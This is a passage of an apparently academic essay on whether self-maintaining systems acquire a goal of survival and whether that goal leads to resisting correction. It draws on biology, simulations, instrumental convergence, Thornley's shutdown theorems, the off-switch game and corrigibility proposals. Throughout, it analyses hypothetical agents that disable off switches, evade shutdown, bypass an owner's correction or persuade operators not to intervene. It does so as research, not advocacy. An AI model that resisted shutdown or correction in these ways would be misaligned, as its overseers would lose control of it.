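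The steering rule matters more for the first premise. It uses [F] and ignores [A], so a starving cell and a well-fed one steer the same way. Barandiaran and Egbert acknowledge that such a system can follow a norm "blindly". They write, "Norms are not mechanisms operating on the system." The norm describes what would have to change for the cell to survive, and has no effect of its own on where the cell swims.

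In the model, the cell's needs never conflict with its steering, because more food is always better. They would conflict if the model were changed slightly so that the sensor also responded to a chemical the cell could not use. The cell would then swim to wherever that chemical was most concentrated, and would starve if there was too little food there.

The *E. coli* mentioned earlier can make this mistake. In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler reported that *E. coli* swam into fine glass tubes containing D-fucose, which resembles the sugar galactose but which they cannot use as food. Mutants that could not metabolise galactose still swam towards it, while ordinary cells were not attracted to some chemicals that they metabolise well. Adler concluded that the bacteria detect the attractants themselves and not the benefit they get from them.

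Not all bacteria steer this way. Barandiaran and Egbert cite experiments in which many species adjusted their swimming to the state of their metabolism. They suggest that a version of their protocell could do the same by responding to [A]. Such a cell could leave a useless chemical as its reserves fell, which would be much better evidence that it was pursuing its own viability. Both kinds of cell make and maintain themselves, so the difference between them must come from how steering connects to metabolism.

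### Habits that maintain themselves

A pattern of behaviour, such as smoking, can also maintain itself. A cigarette relieves the craving that earlier cigarettes helped to cause, and it helps to cause the next one. The habit is precarious, since it tends to weaken if the person stops for long enough. It also has something like needs, such as a supply of cigarettes and regular breaks from work. The smoking that sustains the habit also damages the smoker's lungs.

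*The Problem of Meaning* (Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese, 2022) discusses a proposal to give robots "sensorimotor autonomy", meaning stable loops of sensing and moving that sustain themselves. This is an alternative to making a robot that produces its own body, which engineers have found hard. For example, a controller might strengthen the link between a sensation and a movement each time the robot used it, and let unused links fade. A robot that often turned left at walls would then become more likely to turn left. Kiverstein and colleagues argue that such loops could ground values and goals in much the same way as metabolism does in living things.

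If so, the robot's norms would concern continuing a pattern of behaviour. Turning left at walls could sustain the habit while wearing out the left wheel. To conclude that the robot also has the goal of keeping its body running, we would need further reason to think that its habits depend on its body's survival and that its behaviour responds to this dependence. A smoker's habit, for example, depends on the smoker's survival, but the craving does not weaken just because the lungs are failing.

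Habits also change which corrections threaten a self-maintaining system. Retraining the robot to turn right would destroy the pattern, but switching it off would do no harm if the controller kept its links in memory. A metabolising cell, by contrast, can often survive a change in its behaviour but usually not a halt in its metabolism.

### Organisms that die in reproducing

Pacific salmon stop eating when they return from the sea to breed. They swim upriver on their reserves, breaking down much of their muscle on the way, and most die within weeks of spawning. This behaviour helps a salmon reproduce but not survive, much as a honeybee's sting can protect the hive but kill the bee.

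One explanation is that the salmon's purposes come from natural selection. The philosopher Ruth Millikan did much to develop this account, in which a trait's purpose is whatever earlier instances of the trait did that caused it to spread. Salmon that spawned left descendants, so the swim upriver is for spawning. Survival matters to the extent that it helped earlier salmon reproduce.

Organisational theorists explain purposes by how an organism works now. *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions* (Mossio, Saborido and Moreno, 2009) bases a part's function on what it contributes to the self-maintaining organisation it currently belongs to. A heart is for pumping blood because the circulation it drives keeps the body, including the heart, alive. Barandiaran and Egbert point out that this reverses the usual order of explanation, since evolution selects a trait because it already does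 something useful for the organism. Mossio and Bich add that natural selection requires organisms that can survive and reproduce, so it cannot be the most basic source of purpose.

The selection account explains the salmon's spawning more easily, because spawning does nothing to maintain the fish itself. Organisational theorists can reply that the self-maintaining organisation spans generations and includes both parent and offspring. This reply keeps the link between purpose and self-maintenance, but it makes the lineage the thing that is maintained. On that view a salmon could help its lineage continue by dying, so the first premise would no longer give the individual a goal of survival.

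Salmon avoid bears and fishing nets until they spawn, so their behaviour does serve survival for most of their lives. But survival can be a means to reproduction, and salmon give it up when reproduction requires it.

### Selection without an objective

Selection may shape behaviour that keeps something going without giving any individual a goal of survival. In *Artificial Id* (September 2026), Shkolnikov tested a version of this idea in a simulation. A body moves around a virtual Petri dish with food in one place. A small program, the controller, steers the body for a limited time, measured by an internal clock that runs twenty times more slowly near food. When the clock runs out, a mutated copy of a randomly chosen surviving controller takes over the body. Controllers that keep the body near food therefore last longer and have more chances to be copied.

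The controllers received no reward or instruction to find food, and they could not observe how much time they had left. In the worlds where they had to use their senses, each controller was a linear rule with twenty parameters. Shkolnikov ran 2,048 lineages in parallel for 100 controller lifetimes and repeated each condition with three random seeds. The main measure was occupancy, the share of time the population spent near food during the last twenty lifetimes.

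In World 1, a separate guidance system already pushed the body towards an estimate of the food's location. Selection favoured controllers that added a nearly constant backward push, although Shkolnikov had expected them to learn to steer with their sensors. The backward push kept the body too slow for its heading to update, and together with the guidance system it held the body just inside the food region. Shkolnikov's hand-built steering controller did better, but the backward push evolved more easily.

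In World 2, Shkolnikov made the location estimate out of date, so a constant push no longer worked well. The controllers learned to use a short-range signal that showed the direction of the food, and occupancy rose from 0.034 at the start to at least 0.684. In World 3, Shkolnikov let the controllers learn this signal, then either swapped its left and right or moved the food to a different source.

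| Condition | Occupancy of adapting populations | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| World 2, estimate out of date | 0.684, 0.740 and 0.856 | 0.405 for the best constant push; 0.674 for a hand-built sensing controller |
| World 3, left and right swapped | Above 0.405 with all three seeds | Below 0.01 for populations that could no longer adapt |
| World 3, food moved | 0.802, 0.540 and 0.715 | 0.433, 0.173 and 0.198 for populations that could no longer adapt |

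The frozen populations in World 3 resemble the bacteria that swam towards D-fucose. After the swap, their controllers still followed the old signal, which led them away from the food and shortened their lives. The response they had acquired stopped helping them persist as soon as the signal's meaning changed. The adapting populations recovered because mutation and selection replaced the old response.

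Nobody gave the controllers an objective, but Shkolnikov notes that differences in how long they last supply a population-level fitness criterion. The rule that slows the clock near food was also a design choice. The result therefore supports the fairly narrow claim that selection for lasting longer can produce useful behaviour in controllers that do not represent or track their own survival.

The experiments bear less directly on the step from biological autonomy to a goal of survival, because the controllers do not make their own parts and are precarious only in the extrinsic sense. Three seeds are too few to show how reliably the effect occurs. Shkolnikov says the experiments establish neither self-preservation by an individual controller nor avoidance of shutdown.

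### Whether regulation is already a goal

Bich has a good reply on behalf of the first premise. He starts from Jonas's distinction between serving a purpose and having one. A thermostat serves its owner's purpose but has none of its own. An enzyme serves the cell, and the cell has its own purpose because it produces the parts that keep it in existence. Bich adds a third possibility, actively pursuing a purpose, which he thinks regulation makes possible. A cell makes particular proteins when it needs them and releases energy from sugar faster or slower as its reserves change. These adjustments keep it alive, and it can make them at the wrong time. If we call this a goal in a minimal sense, every regulated cell has one. Kiverstein and colleagues likewise write of an organism's "goal of maintaining its precarious identity".

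The reply shows that a living cell has more than constitutive norms. The cell changes what it does as conditions change, and together these changes usually help it survive. The disagreement is over whether these changes are organised around survival, or whether the cell pursues several narrower outcomes that together normally keep it alive.

If a cell were pursuing survival as such, we would expect it to abandon a signal that had become useless or harmful and try something else. *E. coli* swims toward D-fucose, a sugar it cannot metabolise, which is some evidence that its steering, at least, does not pursue survival as such. Bacteria that respond to their own energy levels come closer to doing so, and an animal that can learn which foods make it ill comes closer still. It seems reasonable to say that survival becomes more of a goal as more of a system's behaviour responds to threats to its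 survival, including unfamiliar ones.

The first premise is therefore true in a minimal sense, but that gives little support to the second. A cell can respond only to what its regulatory machinery detects. *E. coli* takes up dissolved substances when salty water shrinks it, but it cannot detect that a scientist is about to put its dish in a steriliser.

### Corrections that such a system could still oppose

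A system without a goal of survival could still interfere with correction, because it may pursue or restore other things. For example, if a robot vacuum cleaner returns to its dock when its battery is low, its owner can't stop it by letting the battery run down, because it will recharge. But it will do nothing to prevent the owner from switching it off, because it responds to its battery level and not to the prospect of being off. That could change if someone also gave it the ability to plan ahead and a reward for keeping its battery charged.

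Redirection can meet similar opposition. A bacterium that swims up a gradient will follow the attractant if a scientist moves its source, but will tend to swim back if the scientist moves the bacterium instead. A robot with self-sustaining habits might follow a new instruction for a while and then drift back to its old routine, especially if the old links were strong and the new ones had been used little.

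Changes to internal organisation are the easiest to undo by accident. A system that replaces missing parts might rebuild a component that an engineer removed on purpose, because its repair process cannot distinguish a correction from damage. This would obstruct the engineer even if the system wanted nothing and did not recognise that someone was trying to correct it. The engineer could solve the problem by changing the repair process, provided that the system did not restore that too.

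Selection can also undo a change of goals. If an engineer rewrote most of the controllers in Shkolnikov's simulation to avoid food, those controllers would run out of time sooner than the rest, and copies of the food-seeking controllers would gradually replace them. Shkolnikov warns that a larger adaptive system could lose its safe behaviour in this way if breaking a safety constraint helped it persist, although the experiments did not test this. Stopping a population is difficult for a similar reason. If an operator ended one controller's run, a mutated copy of a surviving controller would take over its body.

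## The view that vulnerable agents will be easier to correct

Designers could give a robot a goal of survival, whether or not bacteria have one. Some researchers want to build such robots, with bodies that deteriorate unless the robots look after them. They expect these robots to be more trustworthy than machines with nothing to lose. They accept that the robots would have such a goal but deny the second step of the argument, that the goal has to lead to resistance.

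They write mostly about care rather than correction. They hope that an agent that can be harmed will understand what harm means to people and try to prevent it. If an agent that cares about people also lets them correct it, vulnerability would make machines easier to correct.

### Robots with something to lose

Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, began by asking whose goals an intelligent machine pursues. They answered that a machine in an unpredictable world should have a "meta-goal of self-preservation", as living things do. Organisms stay alive through homeostasis, which keeps body states such as temperature within survivable limits. Man and Damasio thought a machine that did something similar might acquire an equivalent of feelings, which would reflect how well its body was doing and influence its behavior.

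Engineers usually protect robots with tougher parts, but Man and Damasio proposed "introducing vulnerability", a phrase that *Mind the matter* quotes with approval. They discussed a soft electronic skin containing droplets of liquid metal. A tear bursts some of the droplets and changes how the skin conducts electricity, so the robot can detect the damage. In a passage quoted on the website Nerdist, they predicted "better-behaved autonomy" from robots with motives that come from this vulnerability.

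Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues, including Man and Damasio, argued in *Science Robotics* (2023) that current work on artificial empathy overlooks feeling and so promotes "sociopathic behaviors". As a remedy, they proposed AI that is both artificially vulnerable and fully empathic. According to an article from USC Dornsife, part of Damasio's university, human sociopaths at least fear repercussions for themselves, whereas AI has no fear of death to restrain it.

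Fear of repercussions is an unreliable basis for correction. It gives an agent a reason to behave well when it expects to be caught. But if the repercussion is shutdown, fear also gives the agent a reason to hide its mistakes or disable the off switch. The view that vulnerable agents will be easier to correct therefore depends on the agent coming to care about people.

### From mortality to care

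Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues developed the idea into a longer argument in *The Contingencies of Physical Embodiment Allow for Open-Endedness and Care* (2025), retitled *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* in the February 2026 version. They use the terms of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward.

The argument begins with the fact that a physical agent is part of its environment. In many simulations, the world can affect what an agent learns but cannot damage it. A real robot's sensors, motors and controller are objects in the world, so a fall can bend its arm and a low battery can blur its vision.

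A physical agent also drifts towards terminal states, which are states it cannot leave. Its battery runs down and its joints wear out unless it spends energy to prevent this. Christov-Moore and colleagues infer that the agent's fundamental drive is to persist, and cite Maturana and Varela in support. This inference has the same gap as Jaeger's, since a system can need something without pursuing it. The gap matters little here, because a designer can give the agent this drive.

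To avoid terminal states for a long time, the agent has to cope with threats it has not yet met. Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that it will therefore try to keep as much control as possible over its future. They measure this control by empowerment, which the computer scientists Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv defined in 2005. In its standard form, the empowerment of an agent in state s is

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

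where A is the sequence of actions the agent takes over some number of steps and S′ is the state it ends up in. I is mutual information, which measures how much we learn about the resulting state from knowing the actions. The maximum is over all the ways in which the agent could choose its actions, so empowerment depends on what the agent could do, whether or not it does it.

When the outcome of every sequence of actions is certain, an agent's empowerment in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states it can reach. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, give the example of two agents in locked rooms, one of which has a key. Suppose each can reach four places in its room in the time allowed, and the key gives access to four more in the corridor. The agent without the key has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. The agent with the key has log₂ 8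 = 3 bits, even if it never leaves. If the floor were so slippery that every move ended in a random place, both would have zero, because their actions would not affect where they ended up. An agent in a terminal state also has zero, since it can reach only one state and log₂ 1 = 0.

Other agents can enlarge these options. A person who opens the door whenever a robot asks gives it the same 3 bits as a key. Agents can also pool resources and share information. To work with others, the robot has to predict what they need, and Christov-Moore and colleagues suggest it could do so by reusing its model of its own body. They think its interests might then begin to overlap with theirs. If it came to treat others' survival as a continuation of its own, helping them could even extend its striving beyond its own death. It would then care for them, in the sense that its own drives, rather than an outside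 reward, would lead it to support their wellbeing.

These last steps are much less certain than the early ones. The robot can benefit from a person who opens doors without caring about that person, just as it can benefit from a key without caring about the key. Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can also gain empowerment by forcing another to serve it. They present their paper as a proposal for a research programme, and two of the simulation studies they cite help to show which parts of it might work.

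### A pet behind a fence

Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, simulated agents that follow what they call the maximum occupancy principle. The agents get no reward for finding food or completing a task. They try to make their future actions and states as varied as possible, by maximising the expected value of

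Σ γᵗ [α H(A | sₜ) + β H(S′ | sₜ, aₜ)]

over all future steps t. H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. The α term rewards variety in the agent's own actions, and the β term rewards variety in what happens next. The discount factor γ is below 1, so nearer steps count for more.

In one experiment by Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues, an agent shares a small grid with a pet that moves at random. The agent can press a lever in one corner to open or close a fence that blocks only the pet. With β at 0, the fence was open about half the time, and the pet mostly stayed in the area where it started. The agent left the fence open for longer as β increased, and at β = 1 the fence was open nearly all the time. The agent gave up some variety in its own actions, because it used the lever less freely, and the pet gained room to move. The researchers call this a basic form of altruism.

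The agent does this because the pet's position counts as part of the agent's state, so an unpredictable pet adds to the entropy the agent is maximising. In open space, the pet chooses among nine moves, including staying put, so the entropy of its move is ln 9, or about 2.20. If a closed fence rules out three of those moves, the entropy is ln 6, or about 1.79. The closed fence therefore lowers the total the agent is maximising by about 0.41 for that step if β is 1, and has no effect on it if β is 0.

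The agent would do the same for a ball that rolled around at random, and would gain nothing from freeing a pet that preferred to sleep in one spot. The experiment shows that an agent can benefit another as a side effect of what it values, but the benefit depends on a number that the designer chooses. The experiment is also weak evidence about empowerment, which rewards predictable control, because a pet that wanders at random is mostly noise to an agent maximising empowerment.

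### Two agents that can starve

*Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024) provides a more direct test because its agents have to eat. Its design comes from experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the possessor, has food. The other, the partner, has none and in the simplest version cannot act. Each agent's energy is either high or low. At every step, an agent with high energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low, where it stays until it eats. The possessor can eat or pass food to the partner. The run ends if either agent has low energy for ten steps in a row.

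The possessor learns from its homeostatic drive, D, which measures how far its internal state is from its set point. Its reward at each step is proportional to the fall in D:

r = k(Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁)

In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025), an agent's drive, D, is about 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.00 when it is low. If an agent with high energy passes its food to its partner, it has a 10% chance of dropping to low energy, so its expected drive at the next step is about 0.29 higher than if it had eaten. It gets nothing in return, so eating is always better for it, even when the partner is starving.

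Yoshida and Man then included the partner's drive in the possessor's:

D = D(possessor) + 0.5 D(partner)

Feeding a partner with low energy now lowers D by about 1.47, which easily outweighs the risk, and the possessor learned to pass food. It did not learn this when it could observe the partner's energy but that energy did not affect its own drive. When it had the coupling but could not observe the partner, it seems to have passed more food than necessary. When it had both, it passed food more selectively.

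The result held in a harder test, in which both agents could move around a field and collect food. An agent whose energy fell too low could not move until the other fed it, and occasional accidents had the same effect on healthy agents. Although each agent might therefore need the other to rescue it, they still did not learn to help without the coupling.

This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that shared vulnerability is enough to produce care. It is not decisive, because the agents were simple learners that tried to reduce their drive, not to maximise empowerment. The reward formula also includes no penalty for a run ending early. An agent that planned further ahead might have learned that keeping its partner alive was worth giving up some food. But it would then be helping its partner in order to survive, and might stop once the partner was no longer useful.

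In the 2025 study, an agent's own needs helped it estimate its partner's. Each agent's energy produced an outward expression made up of five numbers. The possessor learned to infer its own energy from its own expressions, then used the same method to estimate the partner's. Yoshida and Man tested this on a short track, where the possessor had to carry food from one end to a partner at the other.

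| What the possessor had | Average survival of the pair, in steps |
|---|---|
| Information about the partner's state, without coupling | 356 with the raw expression, 342 with the estimate |
| Coupling to the estimated state only | 2,147 |
| Information and coupling | 2,625 with the raw expression, 2,812 with the estimate |

A partner that starts at its set point and gets no food lasts about 333 steps in this world, so the possessors without coupling did little or nothing to help. Learning to read expressions also mattered. When Yoshida and Man left out that training, pairs with both information and coupling survived for fewer than 1,200 steps on average.

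This supports the suggestion by Christov-Moore and colleagues that an agent can use knowledge of its own body to understand others. The approach worked here partly because both agents expressed the same energy level in exactly the same way, which a robot and a person would not. The possessor also had no reason to act on what it understood until Yoshida and Man added a term for the partner's drive to its own. A designer could add the same term to a machine that nothing could harm.

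### Caring for people and obeying them

Suppose a designer does build care into a robot that brings meals to an old man. Its drive includes his hunger, as the possessor's drive included the partner's. The night before his operation, a nurse tells the robot not to feed him. His hunger raises the robot's drive, so it has a reason to bring him food anyway. If the nurse reached for the off switch, the robot would resist correction because it cares about him and could not relieve his hunger once it was off.

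Yoshida and Man's experiments could not reveal a conflict like this, because neither agent could correct the other. People often care for someone without accepting that person's corrections. Parents, for example, care a great deal about their toddlers but do not let the toddlers overrule them.

A better version of the view would have the robot care about people's control over their lives as well as their comfort. Yang and colleagues describe work on assistants that try to increase a person's empowerment, which lets them help without knowing what the person wants. An off switch gives its owner an extra option, so such an assistant would have a reason to keep the switch working. But the assistant might still discourage her from pressing it, because she could do less without the assistant's help.

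It also matters whose empowerment the assistant protects. Yang and colleagues trained assistants in small grid worlds to increase one user's empowerment, then measured the effect on a bystander. Compared with a reference assistant, the trained assistants reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27% to 96% of the worlds, depending on the conditions. An assistant that can move boxes, for instance, might clear the user's path by blocking the bystander's. Similarly, a robot that tried to empower the old man might take options away from the nurse, even if she is entitled to correct it.

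### Keeping options open and staying switched on

Christov-Moore and colleagues suggest that shared vulnerability, rather than external constraints, may align machines with people. They expect agents that face the same dangers we do to understand our needs better and see more reason to cooperate.

Better understanding could well prevent some conflicts, but an agent that tries to keep its empowerment high would still have a reason to avoid shutdown. In the earlier example, the robot can reach eight places when a person opens its door, which gives it 3 bits of empowerment. If there is a 10% chance that she will switch it off on the way, wherever it goes, its empowerment falls to 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 bits. Disabling the switch would restore the lost 0.3 bits. But if she then stopped opening the door, the robot would have only 2 bits, so it would keep more empowerment by leaving the switch alone.

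The maximum occupancy principle has a similar consequence, because a dead agent has no variety in its future. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues say their framework includes a "survival instinct", with survival valued only as a means. In another of their experiments, a simulated mouse had to reach food while a cat chased it, and it died if caught. The mouse got no reward for escaping, but it still learned to lead the cat around an obstacle and leave the food unguarded, going clockwise about as often as anticlockwise. An agent rewarded for staying alive went clockwise up to 90% of the time.

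If the cat were an operator trying to switch the mouse off, the maximum occupancy principle, which led another agent to free its pet, would lead the mouse to evade correction unpredictably. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas, 2026) extended the principle to agents that cannot observe everything and act partly on their beliefs. These agents switched between seeking food and exploring, depending on their energy and beliefs. An agent like this could in principle act on a belief that someone was about to switch it off.

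A pause should be less of a threat than permanent shutdown. Christov-Moore and colleagues point out that sleep temporarily reduces an animal's empowerment but helps it survive, so an agent that looks far enough ahead has a reason to accept the reduction. Yet they count a state as terminal if the agent can't get out of it by its own actions, even if someone else could restore it. By that definition, a robot switched off for an hour is in a terminal state. If the definition also counted a restart by the operator, a pause would be more like sleep, provided the robot had good reason to expect the restart.

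Other corrections would affect the robot's options differently. It might welcome an engineer who fitted a better arm but try to avoid one who limited its speed. It would lose little by following a new instruction unless doing so prevented it from doing other things.

Vulnerability could also affect the people who correct the robots. *Robot Evolution* raises the possibility that people will become so fond of a robot that they don't switch it off. *Artificial consciousness* reports a call to suspend the study of artificial consciousness until 2050, because a conscious machine might be able to suffer. If Man and Damasio's robots had something like feelings, their owners might hesitate to switch them off even if the robots did nothing to stop them.

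## The view that resistance comes from pursuing goals, not from being alive

A robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to stay switched on, even if it makes none of its own parts and doesn't fear death. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". If survival can be a means to fetching coffee, a goal of survival doesn't depend on biological autonomy. The argument still needs its second step, from having that goal to resisting correction.

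### Why most goals give a reason to survive

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a rational system with almost any goal will also try to become more efficient, gather resources, and stop people from changing its goal or switching it off. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) notes that one of Omohundro's examples was a chess program. The program would try to stay on without being given a wish to live, because it can't win games while it is off. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument, which became known as instrumental convergence. He claimed that some things help with so many goals, in so many situations, that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

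Instrumental convergence and the argument from metabolism predict resistance to different corrections. A cell can often survive a change in what it swims towards, so metabolism gives it little reason to resist one. An agent that wants to make paperclips will expect to make fewer if someone rewrites its goal, so it has a reason to object even though it would keep running. It has less reason to object to a short pause, which only delays its work.

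Tarsney (2025) proved part of the argument in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. In Tarsney's framework, each situation lets an agent choose from a set of lotteries, each of which assigns a probability to every final outcome. One situation gives the agent more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and some extra ones. Tarsney represents our ignorance of the agent's goals by drawing them at random, without favouring any outcome in advance. An agent with random goals is then more likely than not to choose the situation with more power.

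Survival usually gives an agent more power in this sense. A destroyed agent can affect nothing, so its only lottery is whatever happens without it. If a surviving agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing, it has that option and others too.

Suppose a robot's owner will end up with coffee, tea or no drink, and the robot ranks these outcomes at random. The robot can bring about any of the three if it is on, but its owner gets no drink if it is off. Two times in three, the robot's favourite outcome is one of the drinks, so it prefers to stay on. Otherwise its favourite is no drink, so it is indifferent between being off and standing idle, and Tarsney assumes that indifferent agents choose at random. The robot therefore chooses to stay on with probability 2/3 + 1/6, or 5/6.

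This changes if the owner makes her own coffee whenever the robot is off, and the robot spills half the cups it carries. A robot that wanted her to have coffee should then let her switch it off. Tarsney accepts that most real choices involve trade-offs of this kind, and proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict what agents with random goals will do. Predictions based on power are more reliable for an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with it. But developers don't choose goals at random, and they might train an agent to dislike seeking power. Tarsney's result therefore supports a default tendency to survive, but doesn't establish how strong that tendency will be in the systems people build.

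### Thornley's three theorems

In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems about what a useful agent would do about a shutdown button. The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent it from being pressed, or try to get it pressed. For example, if the chance of a press is 50% when the agent leaves the button alone, the agent might be able to lower it to 10% or raise it to 90%.

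| Theorem | Conditions on the agent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First | It thinks at least one step ahead, and it prefers a higher chance of whatever it likes better. It doesn't mind interfering with the button as such. Its preferences are transitive (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C), and they don't depend on what else is available. It is also indifferent to moving probability between prospects it considers equally good. | If it prefers the button to stay unpressed, it will try to prevent the pressing. If it prefers the button to be pressed, it will try to cause the pressing. |
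| Second | Its preferences are transitive, don't depend on what else is available, and are complete, meaning that it either prefers one of any two prospects or is exactly indifferent between them. | If it has no preference between two prospects, anything it likes better than one of them it also likes better than the other. The same holds for anything it likes less. |
| Third | It meets the conditions of the second theorem. It considers two histories equally good if they have the same achievements at each step and the same shutdown time. It is also patient enough to give up some achievement now for more later. | In some cases it will give up achievement now to prevent a later shutdown, or to cause one. The more patient it is, the more it will give up. |

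The second theorem matters because a useful agent must have preferences between many outcomes. For example, an agent whose job is to discover facts might discover between zero and five of them in either a short run, which ends in an early shutdown, or a long run. That gives 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. For runs of the same length, the agent prefers more facts to fewer. If it is indifferent between three facts in a short run and two in a long one, it must prefer four facts in a short run to two in a long one. It can therefore be indifferent between each short run and at most one long run, which limits indifference to 6 of the 36 pairs. In the other 30 or more, it has a preference that it might satisfy by interfering with the button.

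Thornley illustrates the third theorem with the same kind of agent. Here, (50, 0, shutdown) means that the agent discovers 50 facts at the first step and none at the second, then shuts down at the third.

1. The agent would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, as we would expect of any reasonably useful agent. So it prefers (0, 101, shutdown) to (50, 0, shutdown).
2. It places no value on an extra step in which it discovers nothing. So (50, 0, shutdown) is exactly as good as (50, shutdown).
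3. By transitivity, it prefers (0, 101, shutdown) to (50, shutdown).

The agent would therefore give up 50 facts at the first step to avoid being shut down at the second. It might block access to the button instead of finding those facts.

None of the conditions requires an agent to be alive or to value survival for its own sake. A planning program could meet them without producing any of its own parts, while *E. coli*, which does produce its own parts, doesn't predict what it would do after someone presses a button. The theorems also don't imply that agents will always resist. An agent that preferred five facts in a short run to four in a long one might try to get itself switched off, which would violate the conditions for corrigibility in a different way.

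Thornley doubts that we could be confident in the result of training agents to dislike interfering with the shutdown button. An agent that had learned not to block the button might still talk its operator out of pressing it, or might overcome its dislike when the stakes were high enough. Thornley finds no condition that a useful agent could clearly violate in a way that would make it safe to shut down. Completeness is a candidate, and Thornley has since pursued it with agents that have no preference between runs of different lengths.

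### When it pays a robot to defer

Even a robot whose only goal is to benefit its owner can have a reason to disable its off switch. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that has a plan but isn't sure whether it would benefit its owner. The robot can carry out the plan at once, bypassing the switch, or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0 to her. It can also show her the plan and wait for her to let it go ahead or switch it off.

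Suppose the plan is worth either 10 or −10 to her. If the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the plan is good, acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If she never makes mistakes, she will stop the plan only if it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. Waiting is worth less if she sometimes makes the wrong choice.

| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Owner's error rate | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting |
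|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 2 | 6 |
| 60% | 20% | 2 | 4 |
| 95% | 0% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 95% | 20% | 9 | 7.5 |

In this example, a robot that thinks its plan is probably good should wait only if its owner is less likely to be wrong than it is. In the last row, the robot has a 5% chance of being wrong and its owner has a 20% chance, so it would bypass the switch for her own good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it is supposed to do, and the toddler is likely to press an off switch for no good reason, so the car shouldn't give the toddler one.

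They also derive a more general result for a robot whose beliefs about the plan's value follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The robot's incentive to wait, compared with its next best option, is

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π is the probability that the person lets the plan go ahead, π′ measures how quickly this probability rises with the plan's value, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because her choices depend on how good the plan is. The second is what it would expect to lose if she overruled it at random. If the robot is certain, σ² is zero and the first term disappears, so the robot has no positive incentive to wait. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, proving that when people are not fully rational, a robot will leave its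 off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

A robot made as uncertain as possible would keep asking for approval and get little done, so designers can't solve the problem that way. Uncertainty may also stop helping if the robot has another way to learn what its owner wants, because it might disable its off switch, find out, and then decide for itself.

### Making deference a goal

Two proposals from 2025 give a machine reasons to accept correction that don't disappear when it becomes confident. Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, would give it one overriding goal, to help its principals (the people entitled to direct it) guide, correct and control it. The machine would maintain itself only to stay useful to them, and it would stop as soon as they told it to. In one example, an agent notices that it is using more resources than it needs. It cuts its use to 80%,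 decides that 45% would make it too slow to be much help, and asks its principal whether it has chosen well.

Potham and Harms suggest that such a goal might reinforce itself, because an agent with the goal of being correctable would try to fix any flaws that made it less so. They offer this as a hypothesis and propose experiments to test it. The proposal also depends heavily on who the principals are, since the machine has no independent goal that would lead it to refuse a harmful order.

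Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, keeps the ordinary task but ranks it last among five values:

1. Waiting for human approval.
2. Keeping the off switch working.
3. Telling the truth.
4. Avoiding large or irreversible effects.
5. Doing the task well.

The agent maximises a weighted sum of these values, and the weights are far enough apart that a lower value can't outweigh a higher one. Suppose the weights are 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1, and the task's value can range from −1 to 1. Waiting scores +1 on the first value and acting without approval scores −1, so the agent loses 14 points there by disobeying. It can't gain anything on the second value, because waiting does no damage to the switch. The most it could gain on the rest is 8 points for truthfulness, 3 for avoiding harm and 2 for the task, or 13 in total. The agent therefore waits, however confident it is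 in its plan.

Nayebi proves that an agent with suitable weights is corrigible in a single round of a version of the off-switch game where neither side has full information. A corrigible agent may still do harm if a careless person approves a harmful plan. Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can tell, for every agent that someone has tampered with, whether it will ever stop being corrigible. Checks of a limited number of steps are feasible.

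The guarantee for agents that act over many steps is much weaker than it looks, because the proof works only for extremely impatient agents. An agent's discount factor, γ, is the value of a reward at the next step relative to the same reward now. The proof assumes that the safety margin for each value is larger than 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M is the sum of the five weights, with the last one scaled by the size of the task reward. The margin for avoiding irreversible effects is smaller than that value's own weight, and M is more than four times that weight because three of the other weights are larger. The assumption can therefore hold only if 8γ/(1 − γ) is less than 1, which requires γ to be below 1/9. Thornley's third theorem explains why this limitation is serious, since an agent that cares so little about the future is unlikely to be much use. The proof doesn't show whether the design would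 work for more patient agents.

A machine that preserves itself only for its principals' sake could still be biologically autonomous. A program on a rented server couldn't be, because it doesn't make or maintain its hardware. But a robot that made and repaired its own components, so that its constraints depended on one another as a cell's do, would have closure whatever its purpose was. Similarly, the *E. coli* that drug companies grow for insulin still maintain themselves. Running out of power would be bad for the robot in the constitutive sense, even though it would switch itself off when told to.

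Jaeger would probably object that the robot's own existence isn't its primary goal. If autonomy requires that goal, the robot isn't autonomous. But then the first step of the argument is true by definition, and it gives us no reason to think engineers couldn't build a self-maintaining robot that accepts shutdown.

### Shutdown tests on language models

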